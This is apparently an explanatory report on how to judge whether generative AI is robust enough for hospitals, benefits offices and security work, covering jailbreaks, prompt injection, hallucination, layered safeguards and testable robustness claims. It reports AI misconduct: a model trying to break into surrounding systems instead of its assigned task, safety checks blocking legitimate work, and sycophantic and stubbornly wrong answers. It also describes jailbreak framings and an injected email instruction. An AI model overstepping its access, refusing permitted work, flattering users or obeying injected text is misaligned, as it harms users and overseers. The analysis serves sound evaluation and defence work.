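# What evidence would show that generative AI is robust enough for sensitive use

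## How generative AI fails and what robustness means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers that a developer has fitted to vast amounts of text. Robustness is how far such a system keeps behaving acceptably when inputs, users or conditions change, including when someone is trying to make it fail. Hospitals, government offices and security teams are already using these systems, though people with no special skill still find prompts that make them fail. Anyone who approves such a use therefore needs to know what kind of failure it risks.

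### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

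A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A higher temperature gives less probable tokens a better chance (*Entropy in Large Language Models*, 2026). If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is drawn about 88% of the time at temperature 1, about 98% at 0.5, and about 73% at 2. Most applications sample this way because always taking the top token produces less varied text, according to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. Each draw also affects the ones after it, so a model that happens to begin its answer to "Is the sky blue?" with "No" may go on to produce an elaborate justification.

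Generative AI often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on one open model at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. That is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. When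 the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 runs produced the same text, though more slowly.

A fully deterministic system can still give the same wrong answer every time. ACM Queue describes a second source of variation, the wording of the question, which the engineers' fix would not remove. A model might state a fact correctly under 99% of the plausible ways of asking for it and fail under the remaining 1%.

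### Ordinary error, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Generative AI can make errors even when no one is attacking it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such confident falsehoods are called hallucinations. The same model also got a simple counting question wrong, answering 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Newer products still make such errors. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a September 2026 video in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen" and kept to that answer after spelling the word out.

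Kalai and colleagues trace invented facts to two stages of development. In the first, pretraining, the developer fits the model to the patterns of a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so it can only reproduce the birthdays it has absorbed. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach the model not to guess, but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises its score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on one factual test. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no specific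 answer to the other 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

Researchers disagree about whether such errors can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs, while OpenAI holds that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. These positions are closer than they look, because the proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include "I don't know". A system that abstains whenever it would otherwise be wrong is conceivable, but it would leave some questions unanswered. How many unanswered questions a clinic or a benefits office can tolerate is a practical matter outside the scope of the proof.

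A jailbreak is a way of prompting that makes a system give help its safeguards should refuse. Suppose a school runs an AI mathematics tutor with instructions never to give final answers. The tutor refuses when a pupil asks for the answer directly, but when the pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the solution aloud, it writes the play and includes the solution. A request for a weapon recipe can be disguised in the same way. Kumari, in *Explained*, a November 2026 article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, attributes the weakness to a conflict between training a model to follow instructions and training it to refuse some of them. According to the ACM Queue article, some jailbreaks work by gradual escalation, a tactic that also works on people, so a model built to continue text as a person would is in that sense working correctly when it gives way.

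In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. In an example from ACM Queue, someone asks for a summary of an email about a quarterly meeting, and the email contains a line telling the system to reply "I have been hacked!" instead. A vulnerable system prints those words because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text with no firm boundary between them. Real attackers would try to leak files or plant fraudulent links. The same confusion can arise by accident, as when a customer-service system with access to a confidential price list copies the whole list into a reply.

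Sources use "prompt injection" differently, which matters when comparing published figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any input designed to get round safeguards, including jailbreaks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates direct prompting attacks from indirect injection. This distinction is useful because the attacker is the user in a direct attack and someone else in an indirect one. A hospital that lets only its own trusted staff use a system is less exposed to jailbreaks, but a referral letter from outside can still carry an injection, and ordinary errors are just as likely as before.

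### Robustness to variation and robustness to attack

Inputs vary naturally because people misspell words, rephrase questions and bring cases the developer never thought of. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry", but this success did not carry over to a similar word. 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT наконец-то может ответить на вопрос, который был ему не под силу* (2026) reports that a user promptly asked about "cranberry" and was told it has one r, when it has three. The site speculates that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer for "strawberry".

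In an attack, unlike in natural variation, someone picks the input to make the system fail. If a system fails on one phrasing in a million, ordinary users will rarely encounter the failure, but an attacker will search for that phrasing and, once they find it, use it every time. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack, and a system can have either kind of robustness without the other. In 2023, the leading chatbots refused plainly worded requests for forbidden help but complied when researchers appended the right string of characters.

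A system can also fail by refusing too much. A program that refuses everything cannot leak a secret, but it is useless. Real systems have a milder form of this problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same document warns that Astra's safety checks may pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, but it gives no rate. A wrongly blocked task is also a failure for a security team handling an emergency.

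A claim of robustness may cover resistance to attacks but not accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues use the word to mean the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy, and they exclude plain inaccuracy from their scope. A product could pass every test of robustness in that sense and still get drug doses wrong.

### Safeguards, and the difference between a model and a system

Developers usually combine several protections so that one can catch what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that each slice covers the holes in the next.

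Refusal training is the first layer of protection. People rate the model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. Developers also attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. The ratings can be inconsistent, and outsiders keep devising attacks that the training did not include. The next layer is classifiers, which are separate automated filters that check whether a request or an answer should be blocked. Some of them read the model's internal signals while it is composing an answer. Access limits restrict who can use the system and what it can access. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. Developers also monitor past conversations for abuse. They can then close an account or fix a weakness, but they cannot take back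 an answer that someone has already read.

How much protection layered defenses add depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were unrelated. But if the disguise that gets a request past the refusal training also gets it past the classifier, the two together miss closer to one in ten. Testing each layer separately doesn't show whether their misses overlap.

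A test result therefore applies only to the model or system that was tested. The model is the trained network alone, while the system also includes its instructions, filters, tools, permissions, monitoring and human users. In an older test that Kumari cites, Anthropic reported that adding classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It would be badly wrong to quote the 86% figure for the protected product, or to rely on the 4.4% figure after switching the classifiers off. OpenAI reports that in simulated hacking exercises with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems, instead of solving its assigned task, in 56% of tests. The production safeguards were off, and the company says that the figure does not describe normal use, but it still helps show what those safeguards have to contain.

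The "seventeen" video shows how easily people mistake a product for its underlying model. The voice product said it ran on GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee then explained that voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. The clip is therefore not evidence about GPT-6, but it is good evidence about the product, since whether the system passes a question on affects the answer users get.

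The system around a model can also make its failures more harmful. Jailbreaking a chatbot that has no tools only produces text, but the same jailbreak can lead to theft or sabotage if the model is connected to company databases and can run software. If a model's weights are freely downloadable, anyone can run it without the developer's filters and undo much of its refusal training with modest further training. Good test results in one setting also may not hold in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's tests and weaknesses, acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

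### History: from altered images to aligned chatbots

Attacks of this kind are older than chatbots. Through the decade before 2023, researchers studied adversarial examples in image recognition, which are pictures or objects altered, often slightly, so that a classifier misclassifies them. Vassilev and colleagues list well-known cases, including stop signs mistaken for speed-limit signs, autonomous vehicles that swerved into the oncoming lane, and people in glasses misidentified by a high-security system. These classifiers had learned statistical regularities in their training images, and an attacker could exploit those regularities without changing anything a human viewer would think important.

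In 2023 a team from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety and the Bosch Center for AI applied the idea to "aligned" chatbots, which are trained to refuse harmful requests. TechTarget's *Researchers bust ChatGPT guardrails, question gen AI safety* describes how a program used the openly available weights of some models to search for strings of characters that defeated refusals. Many of the strings also worked on products whose weights the team had never seen, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The researchers thought it possible that the nature of deep learning makes such threats inevitable. Another study from this period, summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put the probability of toxic output from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at around 32% on benign prompts and 100% on adversarial ones. Developers have since replaced those models. As of August 2026, *AI Security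 Leaderboard* (2026) found that resistance to jailbreaks varied substantially between providers and between subjects.

### What makes a deployment sensitive

A deployment is sensitive when a failure can seriously harm people, rights, security or essential services. Sensitivity depends on the use, so the same model can be used in both sensitive and non-sensitive deployments. In an example from ACM Queue, a model summarises treatment instructions for bacterial meningitis and keeps the antibiotic but omits a second drug that reduces the risk of complications. A similar omission from the minutes of a staff meeting would only require a follow-up email.

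How sensitive a use is depends on how severe an error would be, whether anyone would notice it before it takes effect, whether the harm can be undone, and what the system is allowed to do without being asked. A label such as "for information only" settles little, because people bring serious questions to general products. Stanford HAI mentions a global survey in which over half of respondents said they would use generative AI in areas such as financial planning and medical advice. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends too heavily on the application, so the organisation that deploys the system has to decide. Many organisations will want a person to check the output. Expert review is among the best protections available, but ACM Queue warns that reviewers tire, that even specialists miss subtle errors, and that people tend to trust a machine's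 answer when it is wrong.

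## Judging what an easily found failure shows

Anyone considering an AI system for a clinic or a benefits office will see examples of it failing long before they test it. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

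By itself, a post like this supports only the conclusion that the failure can happen. People tend to conclude as well that it happens often, that the developer's testing missed it, and that the technology cannot be trusted.

### What each conclusion needs

One genuine example shows that a failure can happen. Examples need checking, because a screenshot may leave out earlier messages that steered the answer. An example is also evidence only about the product and settings that produced it. In August 2025 users found that ChatGPT, newly running on GPT-5, counted three b's in "blueberry". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the part of the product that sends questions to a stronger or weaker model had been broken at the time. The blogger minimaxir (2025) avoided this problem by sending the question directly to the models, 274 times each. GPT-5 Chat was still often wrong, while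 most of the other models were right every time.

To show that a failure happens often, one needs the number of failures and the total number of interactions, which must come from a stated population. The blueberry test gives a rate for one question. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a broader test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to judge 719 hypotheses from business journals. The result is a rate for business hypotheses, and a hospital would need one for its own questions.

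Outsiders seldom see the records that would show whether a developer's testing missed a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became absurdly flattering. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) recounts that users mocked it and the company withdrew the update within days. The problem looked easy to catch, and some testers did notice it. Roth's *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that expert testers had called the model "slightly off" and that OpenAI released it anyway. More testing would not have helped, because the company's mistake was in how it responded to the results. In other cases, blaming the developer would be unfair, because even careful testing can miss a rare failure. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million has a 99% chance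 of not appearing in a test of 10,000 conversations.

To conclude from an easily found failure that the technology cannot be trusted, one needs an argument about what caused the failure and some reason to think the same cause will operate in the intended use.

### A billion users and twenty random questions

OpenAI claims to have more than one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Suppose a billion people each hold one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million goes badly wrong. If one in a hundred of the 1,000 people affected each week posts a screenshot, ten new examples appear online every week, even though the failure rate is only one in a million.

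If the failure rate is *p* and people hold *N* conversations, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, assuming that failures are independent. With a billion conversations, this chance is 99.995% for a system that fails once in 100 million, and virtually 100% for one that fails once in a hundred. Finding a failure online therefore does almost nothing to distinguish two systems whose failure rates differ by a factor of a million. Counting the posts helps little, because how widely an example spreads depends on how funny it is and how many people are looking for failures.

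Suppose a hospital draws 20 questions at random from those its staff ask, and the system answers one of them badly. The observed failure rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. A sample of 20 would contain one or more failures only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and one or none only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit. The interval is too wide to establish much, since it covers both a system that fails once in 800 questions and one that fails once in four. But it excludes a rate of one in a million, because at that rate only about one such sample in 50,000 would contain a failure. This one failure is better evidence of how often the system fails than the 1,000 failures that a billion users would find.

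When strangers can reproduce a viral failure by pasting in the same question, the failure rate on that question must be high, even if hardly anyone would ask it in earnest. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the car-wash question to 53 models through a service that his company sells. On a single run, 42 chose walking, the wrong answer. When he repeated the question ten times, five models were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 were inconsistent. The single run was misleading in both directions, since one model that passed it failed all ten repeats and another that failed it was right in six of ten.

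Researchers sometimes choose test cases because models fail them. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. They rewrote the requests until a strong model failed them, and kept the ones it failed. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, passed 54.8% of them. This doesn't mean that Claude gives bad practical advice 45% of the time, and the researchers say the test is not meant to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

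### An attacker chooses the question

If users send input *x* with frequency *q*(*x*), and the system fails on it with probability *f*(*x*), the failure rate in ordinary use is the sum of *q*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all inputs. This rate can be tiny either because the system rarely fails on any input or because it always fails on a few inputs that almost nobody sends. An attacker will much prefer the second kind of system, because attackers choose their inputs regardless of how often ordinary users send them.

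If each random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker who makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes three million has a 95% chance. Software can make the attempts, and a program that learns from near misses may need far fewer. Once one person finds something that works, others can copy it, as they did with the car-wash question.

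Even a rare failure matters for security. It helps to know how much effort the failure took to find, how reliably it can be repeated, and what an attacker gains from it.

### The case that brittleness rules out trust

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known critic of generative AI. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), his central belief is that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. In an interview quoted by Mind Matters, he says that these systems "have no conception of truth" and are about as factual and reliable as they were when ChatGPT first came out.

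The two claims need different evidence. The first may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether a system is reliable, since a pocket calculator is reliable without any conception of truth. The second is about rates, so a collection of silly answers can't establish it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that grounding answers in relevant documents has begun to make them more accurate, though still not fully accurate.

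Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, seems to make a stronger case in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but argues that in people, one skill is often a good guide to similar skills, whereas an AI system can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks much the same. She cites a study by Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

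If Mitchell is right, a foolish answer matters even when it is rare. A hospital that tests a nurse on ten dosage problems assumes that a nurse who solves those will also solve others, and long experience with nurses supports that assumption. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming this about a language model. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. It would presumably have been less accurate in a clinic that photographed every lesion with a ruler, or none.

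At least some of these failures are failures to apply knowledge the model has, which complicates critics' common view that the models lack understanding. Wu and colleagues took cases in which models had noticed a request's impossible premise but carried out the task anyway, and asked about the relevant fact without the task. The models could often supply it. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, noticed the impossible premise and went along with it in 44% of all the requests. The models' ability to supply the fact counts against the claim that they know nothing about the world, but it offers a clinic little reassurance, because knowledge a model doesn't use in its answer can't help the patient.

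### People fail too, and trust is for a task

A common reply to critics is that people would fail the same tests. Wunderlich had a survey company put the car-wash question to 10,000 people, with two buttons and no context, and only 71.5% chose driving, about as good as GPT-5, which was right in seven of ten runs. The survey probably understates how well people do when they pay attention. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used trained and paid raters for 100 questions with a similar hidden catch, and the raters chose the right action 96.5% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which questions entered the test.

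Human and machine errors also combine differently. If 28.5% of people get a question wrong and their errors are unrelated, two people will both get it wrong about 8% of the time, so a second opinion is useful. Copies of one model don't offer that protection. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks found that four successive GPT models, with extended reasoning switched off, gave the same wrong answer word for word. An organisation that replaces 50 clerks with one model may make fewer errors in total but still be worse off if those errors all fall on the same kind of case.

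People trust a tool for a particular task, not in general. Driverless cars are not chatbots, but they show what evidence for that kind of trust looks like. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, counting crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The study specifies the task, the places, the type of failure and the human comparison. A video of a Waymo car doing something foolish would not overturn its finding. The insurance institute also cautions that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

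This reply answers Mitchell only where someone has taken the measurements. It doesn't help an organisation that has a general-purpose chatbot with a good exam score but no data from its own use. The measurements also have to cover the people who are meant to check the answers. Axios notes that a book about AI and truth contained invented or misattributed quotations, so even a writer who knew the subject well failed to catch them.

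An easily found failure is a good reason not to infer competence in one area from competence in another. When a system has performed well on a representative sample of the intended work, such a failure is a good reason to reject it only if attackers can reach the system or the sample was too small to reveal that kind of failure.

### Whether fixing one failure removes the rest

The oldest reply is that failures get patched. In the days of GPT-3, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's published lists. Marcus agreed, in an answer quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, that the chance of a correct response to any given example had gone up, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Two simple failures from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial test of who was right.

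The first is letter counting. In August 2025 minimaxir asked each model 100 times how many r's are in "strawberry", by then a famous question. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time. GPT-5 Chat had a perfect score, although it did badly on "blueberry". In December, Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (2025) found that ChatGPT got the original word wrong while six other chatbots got it right. The newer model may have regressed, or the app may have behaved differently from a model accessed directly, but in either case the app's user gets a wrong answer.

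The repair that OpenAI announced in April 2026 fixed ChatGPT's count of the r's in "strawberry" but not in "cranberry". 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the same wrong number for "cranberry", and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports a different wrong number, two. In September, ChatGPT's voice mode was still miscounting the e's in "seventeen". So this kind of failure continued after its best-known example was fixed, at least in OpenAI's products. Most of the other developers' models in minimaxir's test counted the r's in both "strawberry" and "cranberry" correctly, which suggests that this kind of failure can be fixed.

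The second failure is the car wash question. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay attributes the wrong answers mostly to small models and to models with thinking switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because the models have learned it. OpenAI's April announcement covered this question too, and 9to5Google found that ChatGPT now answered it correctly. TechRadar's reporter tried GPT-5.5 after the same announcement and still got the wrong answer, which was to walk.

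Retests by chorrocks in May partly support Hay. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with thinking off and passed with it on, but GPT-5.4 failed both ways. DeepSeek R1 had failed in April but passed in May. Mistral's chatbot had been right in two of three modes, but it was right in none after Mistral changed the default model. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain some of the changes.

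Li and colleagues tested whether models that answer the viral question correctly also answer similar questions correctly. They wrote 100 scenarios in pairs that differ by one small fact. For example, someone who wants the car washed should drive, but someone who is only buying a gift card at the car wash can walk. A model should therefore change its answer within each pair. Its score is *p*ᴀ − *p*ʀ, where *p*ᴀ is how often it makes the cautious choice when the hidden requirement applies and *p*ʀ is how often it makes that choice when the requirement is absent. A model that always recommends driving scores zero, although it would get full marks on the usual kind of test.

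GPT-5.4 made the right choice 92% of the time when the requirement applied, but made the same choice 31% of the time when it did not, for a score of 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87. On the questions most like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 was right in only 47% of its answers. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models that never failed Wunderlich's test, was nearly perfect when the requirement applied, but made the cautious choice in 18% of cases where it did not. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.88, scored higher than the raters. The companies' models were July 2026 versions, older than GPT-6 Astra, so it remains unclear whether the newest model has the same weakness.

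Organisations can also try to fix a failure themselves by adding instructions to the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a template that makes the model reason in set steps. With the template alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 runs. With the template inside a longer prompt like those used in real products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs for one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 for another. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, which was small.

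Danilevsky's account of training helps explain why repairs stay so local. A single correction is only one of many millions of pieces of data that shape the model. Correcting a faulty formula in ordinary software changes every calculation that uses it, but training a model on "strawberry" doesn't guarantee that it will handle "cranberry" correctly. On this evidence, Alexander was right that particular failures get fixed, and Marcus was right that similar failures often remain. A developer's announcement that it has fixed a failure is therefore a reason to test variants of that failure.

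### What to record about a failure

Most arguments about a viral failure could be settled, or at least shortened, if the person who found it had written down a few more details. Before drawing conclusions, an assessor should record:

- the exact input, with any earlier messages, attached files and standing instructions, and the complete answer;
- the product, the model it claims to run on, the date and the settings, especially whether thinking was on;
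- how many times the tester tried the same input, each time in a new conversation, and how many of those attempts failed;
- how the input came to light, whether in ordinary work, in a random sample or in a deliberate search, and how many other inputs the searcher tried first;
- what happens with close variants, including at least one where the correct answer is the opposite;
- what counted as a failure and who judged it, because an automated grader that Li and colleagues had told about the hidden requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the requirement was absent;
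- whether the developer already knew, from its published tests or from earlier reports;
- what would have happened next in the intended use, including who would have seen the answer and whether they could have stopped the harm, which is also where any grading of severity has to start.

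## Writing a robustness claim that can be tested

Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that its AI model is robust, and a nurse then finds a question that the model answers dangerously. The supplier could reply that she used last month's version, that no patient would ask that question, that the answer was not dangerous, or that one bad answer in many thousands is to be expected. Any of these replies might be fair. But the supplier never said which version, questions, harms or error rate its claim covered, so no test result could prove the claim right or wrong.

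A claim becomes testable when both sides agree in advance what result would refute it. For a generative AI system, the claim needs seven parts:

- the system version, which means the whole system on a given date and not just the model;
- the use, including what happens to each answer and who can stop it;
- the users and inputs, described closely enough that a tester could draw a fair sample of them;
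- the failure, defined so that two qualified people who read the same answer would usually agree on whether it counts;
- the threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, with what access, skill, time and aim, or else a reason for expecting no attack;
- the tolerable failure rate or, where attackers matter, the effort that an attack should cost;
- the confidence that the evidence must give before the system goes into use. At 95% confidence, for example, a system that fails more often than the tolerable rate has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test.

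### Three invented cases

The right contents for each part depend on the deployment, as three invented cases show. All the numbers in them are invented too.

In the first, an assistant drafts answers to the 2 million messages that patients send through a hospital's website each year. The messages are mostly about medicines, test results and appointments, and a member of staff can read each draft before it goes out.

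In the second, a government benefits office uses an AI agent, which can take actions as well as write. The agent reads incoming letters and emails, looks up the claimant's record and can change details in it, such as the address or bank account.

In the third case, anyone with an email address can open an account to use a company's chatbot. The model is good enough at programming to help someone break into a computer network, and its safeguards are supposed to block requests for such help.

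### A tolerable rate for the hospital

The hospital can work out its tolerable rate from the number of seriously harmful answers it is prepared to accept. Suppose its board decides that at most two a year may reach patients. If *H* is that number and *N* is the number of messages a year, the tolerable rate is *H*/*N*. With 2 million messages a year, that is one in a million.

Staff review lets the hospital accept a less reliable model. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the harmful drafts, a share 1 − *c* still reaches patients, so the model can produce harmful drafts at a rate of up to *H*/(*N*(1 − *c*)). If reviewers catch 90%, the maximum rate is one in 100,000. At that rate, the model would write about 20 harmful drafts a year, and staff would stop 18 of them.

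The hospital now depends on the reviewers' 90% catch rate as much as on the model. If they catch only half, ten harmful answers a year get through instead of two. The 90% also has to be the rate for harmful drafts specifically, because reviewers who spot nearly every typing error may still approve a fluent answer with the wrong dose. A nurse who checks 100 drafts a day would see a harmful one about once every 1,000 working days, so she would get almost no practice at noticing them. The hospital could measure the catch rate by mixing known harmful drafts into the queue, although staff who know about the exercise may read more carefully than usual.

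"At most two" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a long-run average or a ceiling for each year. If the board meant an average, the tolerable rate is one in a million for answers that reach patients, or one in 100,000 for the model's drafts. But at that rate, if failures are independent, the hospital would have more than two harmful answers in about one year in three. If the board meant a ceiling and wanted a 95% chance of staying within it each year, the average would have to be about 0.82 harmful answers a year. The tolerable rate would then be one in 2.4 million for answers that reach patients, or about one in 240,000 for drafts.

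The board has to use its judgment to decide whether two is the right number, and a sensible place to start is the hospital's record without the assistant. If nurses answering the same messages unaided send ten seriously harmful answers a year, two would be a large improvement. If they send none, the hospital would be accepting harm to two patients in return for faster replies, and it should be able to justify that. The hospital needs a separate limit on unhelpful answers.

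### When the claim has to be about attackers

An average works for the hospital because its patients are not trying to make the assistant fail, but some people who write to the benefits office might be. If an odd phrase makes the agent change the bank account on someone else's record, a test on last year's mail would probably miss it, and a fraudster who discovers the phrase can use it in every email.

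The office therefore needs a claim that specifies what the attacker has and what he still cannot do. For example, it could claim that a skilled outsider who knows which product the office uses will not get the agent to disclose or change a record without authority, even with a month of full-time work and up to 10,000 messages. The office can test this by hiring people with those skills and giving them that much time.

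How much effort an attack should require depends on what a successful one is worth. If finding an attack takes a month of skilled work costing $20,000 and each diverted payment brings in $5,000, a fraudster who can use the attack only once will lose money. If it works on 100 records before anyone notices, he takes $500,000. The same resistance to attack could therefore be adequate in an office that checks changed bank accounts daily but inadequate in one that checks them once a year.

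Confidence is harder to state for the office's agent than for the hospital. If a random sample of messages contains no failures, we can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but if five experts attack the agent for a month without success, we have no formula for the chance that a sixth would also fail to break it. The office can instead specify who must attack the agent and what advantages they must have. For instance, it could require that two independent teams fail to break the agent even after seeing its instructions, which a real outsider would not have. It also needs a separate claim, with an ordinary failure rate, for honest letters that the agent misreads.

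The public chatbot has the same problem with averages, since nearly all its conversations are harmless. Its operator must also decide which attackers the claim covers, because an explanation that would greatly help a beginner may be useless to an expert. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends listing the steps in an attack and the tools, skills and resources it requires. Developers can then look for the steps where attackers usually get stuck and make sure the model doesn't help with them.

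The report also lists the thresholds at which developers consider a model dangerous enough to need extra assessment or safeguards. Most of these would be hard to test as written. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and Anthropic's refers to a model that can "significantly enhance" sophisticated attacks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such words leave the decision to each developer's judgement and make companies difficult to compare. It considers thresholds based on the probability of harm more direct but hard to apply reliably, because estimates of future risk are uncertain. Meta's threshold is more concrete. It refers to a model that can break into a company-sized network by itself, from start to finish, when the network follows best security practice. Testers could build such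 a network, but they would first have to agree on what best practice is.

Even a precise threshold of this kind describes what the model can do, but doesn't specify how well the safeguards must hold once a model crosses it. The chatbot's operator needs a claim about the safeguards. The developers' thresholds also mainly cover low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the most capable groups, such as those backed by states. Anyone making a claim with the same limits should state them, so that nobody takes it for protection against a foreign intelligence service.

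Written out in full, the three claims might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Hospital assistant | Government agent | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Model, instructions and filters on a stated date | The same, plus the agent's tools and permissions | The public product with all its safeguards on |
| Use | Drafts answers, which staff check and send | Reads mail and updates benefit records | General conversation and programming |
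| Users and inputs | The hospital's patients, 2 million messages a year | Anyone who can write to the office | Anyone with an account |
| Failure | Two clinicians agree that following the draft could cause serious harm | The agent discloses or changes a record without authority | The chatbot gives working help with breaking into a well-defended network |
| Threat model | No attack expected, because only logged-in patients can write and the assistant opens no attachments | A skilled outsider who knows the product but not its instructions | People with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking and any number of accounts; state-backed groups excluded |
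| Tolerable rate or effort | One harmful draft in 100,000 | No success in a month of full-time work and 10,000 messages | No universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, in 1,000 hours of work |
| Confidence | 95% | Two independent teams fail, even with the agent's instructions in hand | Two independent teams fail, with technical help from the developer |

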